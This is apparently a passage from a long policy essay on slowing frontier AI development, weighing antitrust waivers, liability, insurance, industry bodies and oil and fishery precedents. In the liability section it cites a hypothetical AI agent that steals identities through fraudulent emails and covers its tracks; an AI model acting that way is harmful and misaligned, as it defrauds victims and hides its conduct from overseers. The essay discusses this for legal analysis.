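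Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance rather than an exemption. One rejected an exemption because the developers had shown they lack the right incentives, and recommended regulating AI in advance instead. Felstead, who favours clearer protection for cooperation, also considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy.

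### Would a waiver be enough?

Whether supporters can get from antitrust law to compulsion depends on what would happen after Congress gave the companies permission to agree.

At the lower level of danger in the earlier two-firm example, a firm gains 2.6 by racing whatever its rival does. Permission to sign an agreement doesn't change that, so the firms would also need a penalty for cheating. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, but a waiver could make this one enforceable, and each firm could then put up a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the deposit would have to be more than 5.2, which is more than a firm earns under mutual restraint. If they caught nine cases in ten, about 2.9 would be enough. American courts usually strike down contractual penalties far above the likely loss, so Congress might have to approve these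 in advance. The firms would then have consented to penalties much like those of a binding law.

At the higher level of danger, both firms would hold back if each were at least 87 percent sure that the other would too. An antitrust waiver that let them share inspection reports and start on the same day might well be enough.

A 2006 survey of cartel studies by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that new entrants and changing market conditions ended agreements among competitors more often than cheating did. Cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year or so. Amodei hopes to gain only an extra year or two, and a legal pact with inspectors has advantages that a secret cartel lacks. But conditions in AI change unusually fast, and a limit on computing power could become useless if someone found a way to train a model with much less computing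 power.

A firm that refuses to join is harder to deal with. In the two-firm example, a firm that sees no danger expects 5 whether both race or both hold back, so it gains nothing from the agreement. It would earn 8 by staying out while its rival held back. The other firms could make the agreement conditional on everyone joining, but this would give the most optimistic firm a veto. They could offer the firm that refuses money or technology, but others might then hold out for the same. They could also refuse to do business with it, but antitrust law may treat that as an illegal boycott. A waiver for safety conversations wouldn't cover such a boycott, and a waiver that did would give the large developers the power over smaller competitors that Ferguson and Gomez fear.

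New entrants could undo the agreement more slowly. Suppose the members halve their speed while a company one year behind continues at full speed. It would catch up in two years, after an eighteen-month agreement had ended. A company only three months behind would catch up in six months. Frontier training is expensive enough to keep most newcomers out for a while, so the more immediate threat comes from established developers just behind the leaders and from companies in countries that the waiver doesn't reach.

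An agreement could therefore work without compulsion if all the companies near the frontier took the danger seriously, inspectors could see their progress, and no other developer could catch up before the agreement expired. Under those conditions, forcing the companies to do what they had already agreed to do would add little to their safety, although a state might still want a stricter limit to protect everyone else. Compulsion matters most for a developer that would refuse to sign.

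Congress could offer a temporary antitrust waiver and pass a mandate that takes effect if a frontier developer refuses to join the agreement by a set date or breaks its terms. Companies that dislike the mandate would then have a reason to accept the agreement. But a company that preferred the mandate, perhaps because it would hurt a rival more, could trigger it by refusing to sign.

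## Could liability or an industry body do the work instead?

A developer that refuses to join a pacing agreement will still slow down if racing becomes unprofitable. A regulator can make racing unprofitable with fines or bans. A court could do the same by making the developer pay for the harm it causes, as could an industry body with the power to shut rule-breakers out of the market. If either alternative would work as well as a binding law, supporters of the law are wrong to say that only it can secure restraint.

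### When a developer can afford the damage

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley asking why AI companies should get an antitrust exemption when Congress could make them liable for what their bots do. Around the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

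Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion. If it races, it has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $500 billion. It could remove that risk by spending $3 billion on a slower, more careful programme, but it would keep the money if it were not liable for the accident. Liability gives racing an expected cost of $5 billion, so the firm pays for the careful programme, and no official has to know what the programme contains.

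*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), the strongest scholarly case for liability, begins with the advantage that courts can wait to see what harm occurs. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is and which precautions are worth their cost, while experts disagree about both. Liability also gives companies a reason to keep looking for ways to prevent injuries, since they pay for each one, whereas a company that only has to satisfy a regulator has little reason to do more than the rules require. And it protects people who are not customers and so cannot punish a careless company by taking their business elsewhere.

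Weil favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating frontier AI development the same way. Under negligence, the more usual rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done.

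### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

If the accident would cost $10 trillion, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $100 billion, and the public gains from any precaution that costs less. But the firm cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it would refuse a precaution that cost $30 billion. It would also gain nothing by reducing the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, since it would be bankrupt either way. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Even $10 billion may overstate the incentive to be careful, because much of an AI company's value lies in future profits, which a disaster might wipe out anyway.

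In the earlier two-firm example, a disaster already leaves both firms with nothing, so liability for it would not change the payoffs. But at the lower level of danger, a firm that expected to pay more than 2.6 in damages for smaller accidents would stop racing, just as it would under a fine of that size. For those accidents, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) goes too far in concluding that ordinary liability law does not address the race between developers.

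Courts could try to close the gap by awarding punitive damages for near misses. Suppose the carelessness that risks a $10 trillion disaster also creates a 30 percent chance of a minor accident. If a court added $300 billion in punitive damages after a minor accident, the firm would face another $90 billion in expected costs, bringing the total to the full $100 billion. Weil proposed punitive damages of this kind in 2024. But a judge would have to put a price on a disaster that never happened, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. The Hugging Face attack did so little economic damage that OpenAI would have paid almost nothing under this limit. Congress could set larger fixed penalties for near misses, but those would amount to regulatory fines.

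### Proof, delay and overconfidence

Victims also have to win their cases. If they won only half the time, the firm facing a $500 billion accident would expect to pay $2.5 billion, and the $3 billion precaution would no longer be worthwhile. Doubling the damages would restore the incentive but take everything the firm owns.

Weil imagines a user asking an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals identities through fraudulent emails and covers its tracks. The victims may be unable to name a specific precaution by the developer that would have stopped it. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer pay if the same conduct by a human would be unlawful, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the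 harm to a particular model.

Strict liability can also have exceptions. The Law Commission of England and Wales is consulting until January 2027 on whether AI models should count as products under the strict liability law for defective goods. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) explains that this law excuses a producer if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could use this defence when a model behaved in a way that nobody had known to test for.

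Courts are slow as well. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008. A judgment that may come many years later is a weak deterrent to executives who expect the AI race to be decided in two or three years.

Weil is right that a court doesn't need everyone to agree on the danger beforehand. But liability deters a company only as much as the company expects to pay. A firm that puts the chance of the $500 billion accident at 0.1 percent expects to pay $0.5 billion, so it refuses the $3 billion precaution. Liability therefore deters the most optimistic developer least, and that developer can keep the more worried ones racing.

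### What compulsory insurance could repair

If the law made every frontier developer buy insurance, the insurer's estimate of the danger would replace the developer's own. The developer would also pay before an accident, and the insurer could refuse to cover a developer that kept inspectors out. If the 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster applied each year, a full policy would cost at least $100 billion a year. A developer that could halve its premium by spending $30 billion on safety would do so.

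No insurer could sell that policy. Thomas reports that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million of cover, less than airlines buy for a single aircraft. American law makes reactor owners jointly fund further compensation, which raises the total to about $16 billion, or 0.16 percent of $10 trillion. An insurer that promised more than it owned would, like the developer, be unable to pay the full damages. The government could insure the rest, but its officials would then have to assess each developer's safety to set the premium, much as a regulator would.

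Insurance might still improve basic safety. According to Thomas, cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and succeeded only recently by requiring established precautions such as prompt software updates. AI insurers could likewise require good protection for model weights. But they have little past experience to use in pricing new dangers.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage of his November 2026 essay that thezvi reprints, he writes that AI law should not replace or weaken existing liability, but he disagrees that liability alone can ensure safety. Companies would remain liable even if they complied with the new rules, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports. However, Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. A court applying that standard would probably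 ask whether a developer had followed accepted safety practices, not whether it had trained the model too soon. His version of liability would therefore do little to slow development, leaving more of that task to regulation.

Legal scholars writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, see liability as important but secondary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Strict liability would also depart from American practice. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* observes that the United States has usually shielded providers of foundational technologies, such as railways, from most lawsuits over other people's misuse of them.

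### What gives an industry body its power

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes rules for its own industry and enforces them against its members. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. AI developers have the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to share safety research and coordinate their work on risk.

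| Body | Who must join | Main penalties | State power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Every brokerage firm | Fines, suspension, a permanent ban from the business | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals |
| INPO | Nobody by law, but every US nuclear operator belongs | A bad grade, pressure from other operators, dearer insurance | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant |
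| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Loss of membership | None |

The threat of expulsion can stop a firm from racing if the firm needs its membership to do business. In the two-firm example at the lower level of danger, a firm expects 7.6 from racing alone and 5 from holding back. If expulsion would leave it with nothing, a 35 percent chance of it is enough to make the firm hold back. But a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would keep all its customers. By Thomas's count in April 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, and it lost no right to train or sell models by staying out.

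FINRA can threaten expulsion only because federal law makes membership compulsory, and even then it depends on a public agency, the SEC. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. State backing also doesn't guarantee good policing. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) quotes the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it.

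INPO comes closer to a voluntary success. It inspects plants, grades them and shows the grades to the chief executives of the other operators. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that they care because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's pressure helped to force out the owner's top executives only after the shutdown.

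AI developers may also fear that one company's disaster would discredit them all, but they compete for the same customers. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other or by closing a reactor for repairs.

### Proposals for a statutory AI body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by the industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration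 was considering a similar plan. Altman and Musk praised the idea, but according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. If membership were voluntary, Meta could decline to join, and the body would then have little power over it.

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, would make membership compulsory from the start. Congress would set thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending, and every developer above them would have to join. A new federal agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organization and have the final say over its rules and penalties. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without them, the Forum could suspend the model, fine the developer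 or, in extreme cases, ban the company from operating. The agency could also have the power to sue if the Forum failed to act.

The main advantage of an industry body is speed. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could update its tests the same way, without waiting for Congress. It could also pay market salaries from members' fees and borrow technical staff from the developers. The statute would protect members from antitrust suits over the rules they wrote together.

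This would still be binding law, because membership would be compulsory and the body's fines would have the force of federal law. Unlike under direct regulation, the companies would write the first draft of the rules.

That matters because the companies share an interest in lenient rules, even if each wants its rivals to follow them. Thomas expects about a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, so the independent directors would need at least thirteen seats for a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to banks paying agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. In a letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asks the Senate to let the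 government set the standards instead of the companies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a self-regulatory organization only as one part of AI regulation.

Some states are giving part of the work to private auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. When Thomas discussed California's SB 813 in April, the bill left participation voluntary and offered a liability benefit to companies that passed. Such a benefit attracts developers that expect to pass, but a developer that prefers to race can forgo it. The benefit also weakens the liability that Amodei wants to preserve.

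### When direct regulation would be unnecessary

Liability could be enough if a developer and its insurers could pay for the worst plausible accident, victims could usually prove who had caused it, and judgments came soon enough to influence today's decisions. A limited break-in by an identifiable company's AI agents comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a pandemic started with a model's help or the loss of control over a powerful AI system does not.

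A voluntary industry body could be enough if every developer near the frontier joined and each would lose more by leaving than it could gain by racing. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could impose that loss by refusing to deal with non-members, although this might count as a boycott under antitrust law. The members would also have to agree on rules strict enough to protect outsiders as well as themselves.

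An industry body set up by statute could replace detailed government rules if the agency supervising it had full access to developers' models, could overrule it quickly, and had the staff to judge when to do so. An agency with those powers and that expertise could also write many of the rules itself, so the case for leaving them to the industry depends on whether the government can hire enough people who understand frontier models.

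## How did law end the races for oil and for fish?

American oil companies and fishing fleets once lost money by racing each other, and governments ended much of the racing by law. The races destroyed oil and fish that could have been sold, so nearly everyone in both industries had a financial reason to stop. If competitors could ever solve a collective-action problem by agreement, they should have been able to solve these. They mostly failed, which supports the case for binding law. But the laws took a long time to work well, and some of them started new races.

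### Why oil companies drilled too fast

Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it flowed from under a neighbour's land. A reservoir usually lies under several landowners' property, and each owner leases the drilling rights to an oil company. If one company leaves oil in the ground for later, a neighbouring company may pump it out, so each drills early and pumps as fast as it can.

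Pumping oil too quickly leaves much of it in the rock for good. Underground gas, some of which is dissolved in the oil, and water push the oil up the well. When companies pump too fast, the gas escapes first, the pressure drops, and the remaining oil thickens. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites a federal estimate from the 1920s that competing companies recovered only 20 to 25 percent of the oil, when controlled pumping could have recovered 85 to 90 percent. The higher figure was probably too optimistic, since a trade journal in 1957 put recovery at 44 percent even for fields under a single operator. That is still about twice the share that competing companies were estimated to recover.

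The race also wasted money on wells. On the Hendrick field in West Texas, companies drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 each. One well for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly.

### East Texas

In October 1930, drillers found the largest oil field yet known in the United States, in East Texas. The oil was shallow, a well cost only about $26,000, and many small landowners had drilling rights to lease, so small companies could easily start drilling. By early 1933, more than 1,000 companies had drilled over 10,000 wells. Stephen F. Austin State University's *The general restored order in East Texas field* recounts that the price of a barrel fell from almost a dollar to six cents.

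The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, ordered production cuts in April 1931. Many companies ignored the order, and others sued. In July a federal court ruled that the commission was trying to raise prices rather than prevent waste, and state law did not allow it to do that. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, Governor Ross Sterling was receiving hundreds of telegrams a day from people in oil and other businesses who wanted stronger conservation laws. In August he declared martial law, citing the "reckless, unlawful and criminal handling" of the wells, as the Ashburton Guardian reported in *Martial Law* (1931). About 1,200 National Guardsmen helped shut down the field.

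The wells reopened after 19 days, TIME's *East Texas Prorated* reported, under a new order that limited each one to 225 barrels a day and the whole field to 400,000. According to *The Oil Wars*, the price of crude jumped from two cents to 85 cents almost overnight. The order conserved oil, but it also worked like a cartel, and the founders of OPEC later studied the Texas commission as a model. Critics who call AI pacing a cartel could fairly cite this precedent, in which there was a sound reason for restraint and producers also got a higher price.

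The limit on each well then started a race to drill more wells. The 400,000-barrel total was enough to give 225 barrels to each of about 1,780 wells, roughly the number the field had. A company could get a larger share by drilling another well, and for the next year and a half companies drilled about 110 a week. To hold down the total, the commission kept lowering the allowance, which reached 37 barrels per well by December 1932. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels to wells that needed a pump, so companies spent $3,500 per well to put pumps on wells that flowed without them. A congressional committee later found that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000 each cost almost $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

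Companies also pumped more than their quotas and smuggled the extra "hot oil" out of Texas. Production peaked in May 1933 at over a million barrels a day. That year, Congress let the president ban interstate shipments of hot oil. The Supreme Court struck down the provision in January 1935, and within weeks Congress passed a replacement, the Connally Hot Oil Act. Texas had struggled to police thousands of wells, but the federal ban made the illegal oil harder to sell. Libecap and Wiggins find that only the military occupation controlled the field's output before the federal government stepped in.

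### How many companies can agree?

Companies on some other oil fields managed much better. Using figures from early in each field's life, Libecap and Wiggins compare five large fields by their effective number of companies, meaning the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration of ownership.

| Field | Effective number of companies | Private agreement to limit output | What made companies comply |
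|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | The agreement itself |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | The agreement at first, then state rules |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | State rules |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | State rules |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Troops, and later federal law |

The companies at the Yates oil field agreed to keep production below 150,000 barrels a day, although their wells could have produced far more. Nobody was breaking the agreement, but the companies asked Texas to enforce it because they feared antitrust prosecution, much as AI developers do now. At Oklahoma City, a separate agreement lasted until the field spread under the city, where small plots let in many small companies. In a little over two years, 57 more companies arrived, most with fewer than five wells.

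The United States has an estimated five to ten frontier AI developers, which makes the industry look more like the Oklahoma City oil field than the East Texas one. Five fields are a small sample, but they suggest that developers could reach an agreement voluntarily, and that a state could probably enforce a limit if they didn't. They also suggest that both agreement and enforcement would get much harder if frontier training became cheap enough for dozens of newcomers.

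Large oil companies generally supported limits, and small ones broke them or fought them in court. Large companies owned more of each reservoir, so they suffered more of the damage from fast pumping, while a small company could profit by draining its neighbours. In July 1931, operators at Oklahoma City voluntarily closed nearly half the field's wells, and five of the ten largest companies owned most of the closed wells. The large AI developers may likewise support pacing because of what they stand to lose in a disaster. They may also want to hold back smaller rivals, and the oil companies' record doesn't rule out either motive.

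### Why owners refused to share a field

Under quotas, many companies still drilled into the same reservoir. Unitization instead has one operator run the whole field, while all the companies share the costs and proceeds. The operator has no neighbour to race, so it drills only the wells it needs. Trade estimates from the 1940s suggested that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping on some kinds of field. Yet by 1947 companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields.

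Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, trace this failure mainly to what each company knew about its own lease. Each company learned about its part of the reservoir by drilling, and outsiders could not easily check its engineers' records. The shares also had to be permanent, because once an operator has closed some wells and pumped water down others, nobody can tell whose lease a barrel came from. If a company signed while it thought the others undervalued its lease, it would therefore lose money for as long as the field lasted.

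Suppose a field is worth $100 million if the companies unitize now and $95 million if they wait a year. The others offer one small company a 4 percent share, but it expects next year's data to show it deserves 5. It gets $4 million by signing now and $4.75 million by waiting, so it waits, and the field loses $5 million in value. A large company that expects its share to rise from 40 to 41 percent would lose about $1 million by waiting, so it signs. The others can't easily buy out the small company, because every company would then claim to have an undervalued lease.

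Engineers on the Prentice field in Texas disagreed by 60 to 100 percent about how porous the rock was, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. Companies on the Slaughter field never agreed on a single unit and split it into 28. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between the units, they drilled 427 extra wells, which cost about $156 million.

### What compulsory unitization achieved

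Texas antitrust law effectively prohibited unitization until 1949, when the legislature allowed companies to form a unit if all of them agreed. This was close to an antitrust waiver, since no company had to join. Oklahoma passed a compulsory unitization statute in 1945, and from 1951 companies with 63 percent of the acreage could ask the state to force the others to join. In Wyoming, where the federal government owned much of the land, companies usually formed a unit before anyone drilled.

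In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) calculate how much of each state's oil came from units that covered a whole field.

| State | Rule | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Mostly early units on federal land, by majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | Compulsory once a large majority agreed | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Unanimous consent | 0% | 20% |

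Oklahoma's power to compel mattered in practice, since 134 of a sample of 261 units there had less than unanimous support. After adjusting for the size and depletion of fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that Oklahoma's rules raised its share above that of Texas by 37 percentage points on average over the period, but by only 14 points in 1975.

Even the lower estimate may overstate the effect of compulsion, because the comparison leaves out partial units, which were common in Texas. In 1971 the 15 largest partial units produced 26 percent of the state's oil. With the 14 percent from complete units, that makes 40 percent for Texas, compared with 35 percent for Oklahoma. Weaver (1986) also set out to explain how Texas achieved substantial unitization without a compulsory statute. Partial units still waste oil and money, as the Slaughter field shows, and the 1957 trade estimate put their recovery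 at 39 percent instead of 44. Compulsion therefore seems to have made units more complete, but the evidence that it brought much more oil under shared management is weaker.

Timing probably mattered more. Before drilling, companies on federal land didn't know who had the best lease, so they could divide the proceeds by acreage. The government also rewarded them with longer leases and an exemption from the limit on how much land each could hold. On older federal fields, companies could get the same exemption, but they had already drilled and knew what they had to lose, so their negotiations often broke down just as they did in Texas.

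The companies that refused to join units also fought laws that would make them join. Their opposition weakened Oklahoma's first statute, which required 85 percent approval, exempted old fields and applied only after companies had finished developing a field. In 1947 opponents forced a repeal vote in both houses of the legislature, but the repeal failed. By 1951 one unitized field was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it otherwise would have, and the legislature lowered the approval requirement to 63 percent with little controversy. In Texas, small producers were more numerous and blocked every bill to make unitization compulsory for at least 26 years. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that politics explains only part of the difference between the two states, and that their patterns of land ownership also matter.

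### How a catch limit shortened the fishing season

Fish also belong to whoever catches them. To protect the stock, regulators often limit the year's total catch and close the season once boats reach the limit. This can save the fish but also make boats race harder to catch as much as they can before the season closes.

Suppose 100 boats share a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes, and each can catch one tonne a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat lands ten tonnes. If one owner buys a boat that catches twice as much, it lands almost twenty tonnes. The other owners then buy bigger boats too. Each boat again lands ten tonnes, but the season lasts five days and every owner has paid for a bigger boat. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, write that controlling the total catch leaves the incentive to race in place and "can even make racing worse".

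Alaska's halibut fishery is the best-known example. The season lasted months in the early 1970s, but by the early 1990s crews in the main fishing areas had only two or three openings a year, each of about 24 hours. They went out in bad weather because missing an opening meant losing at least a third of the year's fishing time, and so much fish arrived at once that processors froze most of it. In 1995 regulators gave each eligible owner an individual quota, a fixed percentage of the total catch. The season that year ran for eight months, from mid-March to mid-November. An owner with a quota of ten tonnes gains nothing by catching it before everyone else, and so has no reason to buy a bigger engine to outrace other boats.

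Halibut is an extreme case. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, looked for the same effect in 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, which include individual and group quotas. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares at the time, and used monthly data to compare changes in how the catch was spread over the year. On average, catch shares added about a month to the time a fishery took to land 80 percent of its catch.

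Managers chose which fisheries would adopt catch shares, so the matched fisheries may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The comparison is still much better evidence than halibut alone because it accounts for changes that affected both fisheries in a pair. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, which tended to be for cheaper species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones. Birkenbach and colleagues suspect that crews rushed to catch the cheaper fish so they would have more time for the valuable ones. Even individual shares can shift a race from one activity to another if they cover only one at a time.

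### Who received the shares

Individual quotas turned a public resource into a valuable private right, and someone had to decide who would get it. For halibut, regulators gave free quotas to people who had owned or leased boats, based on their past catches. Crew members who had done much of the work were given none and had to buy quota later if they wanted it. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* reports the wider complaint that catch shares concentrate quota in corporations at the expense of small operators. In 1996 Congress banned new individual quota programmes, and the ban lasted until 2002.

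Shares based on past catches also reward the boats that raced hardest. Fishers who expect such a law have a reason to catch more before it takes effect. Any formula for dividing up a limit on AI training would have the same problem, since a developer could train as much as possible beforehand to claim a larger share.

### Foreign fleets and shared fields

Quotas for American boats would have achieved little if foreign fleets could take the fish they left. From 1977 the United States claimed control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles, and it gradually excluded Soviet, Japanese and other foreign boats. Other coastal states made similar claims. Control of the whole fishery made a solution possible, but American boats soon replaced the foreign ones and the race continued among them.

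Two states can agree to jointly manage a resource that crosses their border. Britain and Norway signed a treaty to unitize the Frigg gas field in the North Sea in 1976, and production began the next year. Australia and East Timor found it harder to agree on Greater Sunrise, a group of fields in the Timor Sea. Their 2003 agreement would have given East Timor about 18 percent of the revenue. A treaty in 2006 raised this to half, and another in 2018 raised it to at least 70 percent. By 2023, no company had started production. The two governments had disagreed about the maritime boundary, the division of revenue and the route of the pipeline. Rival states that tried to divide the gains from AI would have no boundary or geological survey to start from.

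### How far the comparison applies to AI

Restraint in these industries preserved something the producers could sell later. An oil company that pumped more slowly could recover more oil, and a fisher with a quota could sell fresh fish at a better price. These cases therefore support the argument for a law when all the companies it binds would gain from restraint. They are less relevant to a law that protects outsiders, which might only cost AI developers money. Pollution law is a closer precedent for that, because a factory owner seldom profits from cleaning up the air downwind. Small oil companies resisted for decades even though restraint would have greatly increased the total oil to share, so legislators should expect at least as much resistance from AI developers who would lose money.

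A fishing quota also removes a reason to race that might remain under a limit on each AI developer. A fisher's ten tonnes are worth about the same no matter who else lands ten tonnes. But AI customers often want the best model, so two developers with equal allowances of computing power would still compete to make better use of them. They might spend more on researchers, data or more efficient training methods, as the oil companies spent more on wells. This would be harmless if the limit still held back dangerous capabilities, but it could make a law ineffective if the law restricted only one input, such as computing power.

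Unitization would remove more of the incentive to race. The equivalent for AI would be a joint project whose members shared the revenue, so that no member lost customers when another made a discovery. OpenAI made a one-sided version of this commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting a careful project with compatible values if it came close to building AGI first. Unlike a unitized oil field, a joint AI project would put control of a very powerful technology in a few hands, which is a serious disadvantage.

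AI capabilities also spread by copying. When one company pumps a barrel of oil, nobody else can have it, but rivals can often reproduce a training method without taking it away from its inventor. A developer therefore loses less by coming second, which weakens the reason to race. But copying also makes a limit harder to enforce. Inspectors could follow illegally produced oil along pipelines and railways, while a copied method or stolen model weights can cross a border in minutes. A developer, unlike an oil field, might move to escape a regulator.

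Regulators can count barrels and weigh fish, but Texas still needed years and federal help to stop oil companies from cheating. AI capability has no comparable unit, and after eleven weeks of study METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic's speed-up. Computing power is easier to measure, but the capability developers get from a given amount keeps changing.

The oil and fishing laws mostly came after the damage was obvious. Congress first encouraged unitization on federal land in 1930, after competitive drilling on a large California field had begun to reduce the government's income. Opponents of unitization in Oklahoma gave up once they could see the extra oil it produced. Supporters of an AI pacing law could not point to such clear proof that it was working, because nobody can count disasters that did not happen. Waiting for visible damage would be much more dangerous if the damage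 might be irreversible. Smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, may persuade some legislators earlier.

Oil companies on federal land offer a more hopeful precedent, because they agreed before they knew who would gain most. AI developers already know a good deal about who is ahead, so a limit on today's models would have obvious winners and losers. They know much less about who would be first to fully automate AI research. Rules for that stage might be easier to agree on now than after one company has reached it.

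## Should the law set safety floors or limit the pace?

A safety floor is a minimum standard, such as a test before release or strong protection for a model's weights, that a developer must meet however fast it advances. A limit on pace caps how fast, or how far, capabilities may advance. A floor makes careless development more expensive for every firm but doesn't remove the reward for being first. A limit on pace shrinks that reward, because no firm can get far ahead, but officials need a way to measure progress.

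A floor can even make a race more tempting, because it makes racing safer. In the earlier two-firm example at the higher level of danger, a firm that raced alone had a 40 percent chance of disaster. Its expected payoff was 4.8, so it preferred mutual restraint, which was worth 5. Suppose a floor halves every chance of disaster. Racing alone is now worth 6.4, and each firm does best by racing whatever the other does. The floor cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 25 percent if the firms would have raced anyway, but raises it from zero to 25 percent if they would have trusted each other enough to hold back. A limit on pace could restore the incentive for restraint by shortening the lone racer's lead. If the racer earned 6 instead of 8, barring disaster, its expected payoff would fall back to 4.8, and each firm would again prefer to hold back as long as its rival did.

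Some floors also slow the race, because meeting them takes time. Suppose a developer trains a stronger model every four months, using each one to help build the next, and an agency takes two months to approve a model. If the developer needs approval only to sell the model, customers get each model two months later, but the developer still trains three a year. If it also needs approval to use the model in its own research, and can do nothing useful while it waits, it trains two a year. The same wait has more effect as development speeds up. Once AI has cut the training time to one month, a two-month wait reduces the pace from twelve models a year to four. Real developers would find useful work to do while waiting, so these figures are upper limits on the slowdown.

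### Testing on the model of aviation

Amodei's June 2026 plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, consists almost entirely of safety floors. It follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. A government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. It could also reverse the release of a model that had passed. Developers would also have to protect their model weights, regularly attack their own defences to find weaknesses, and promptly report accidents.

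A developer could cheat by hiding information about a model from testers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a similar case in aviation, the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

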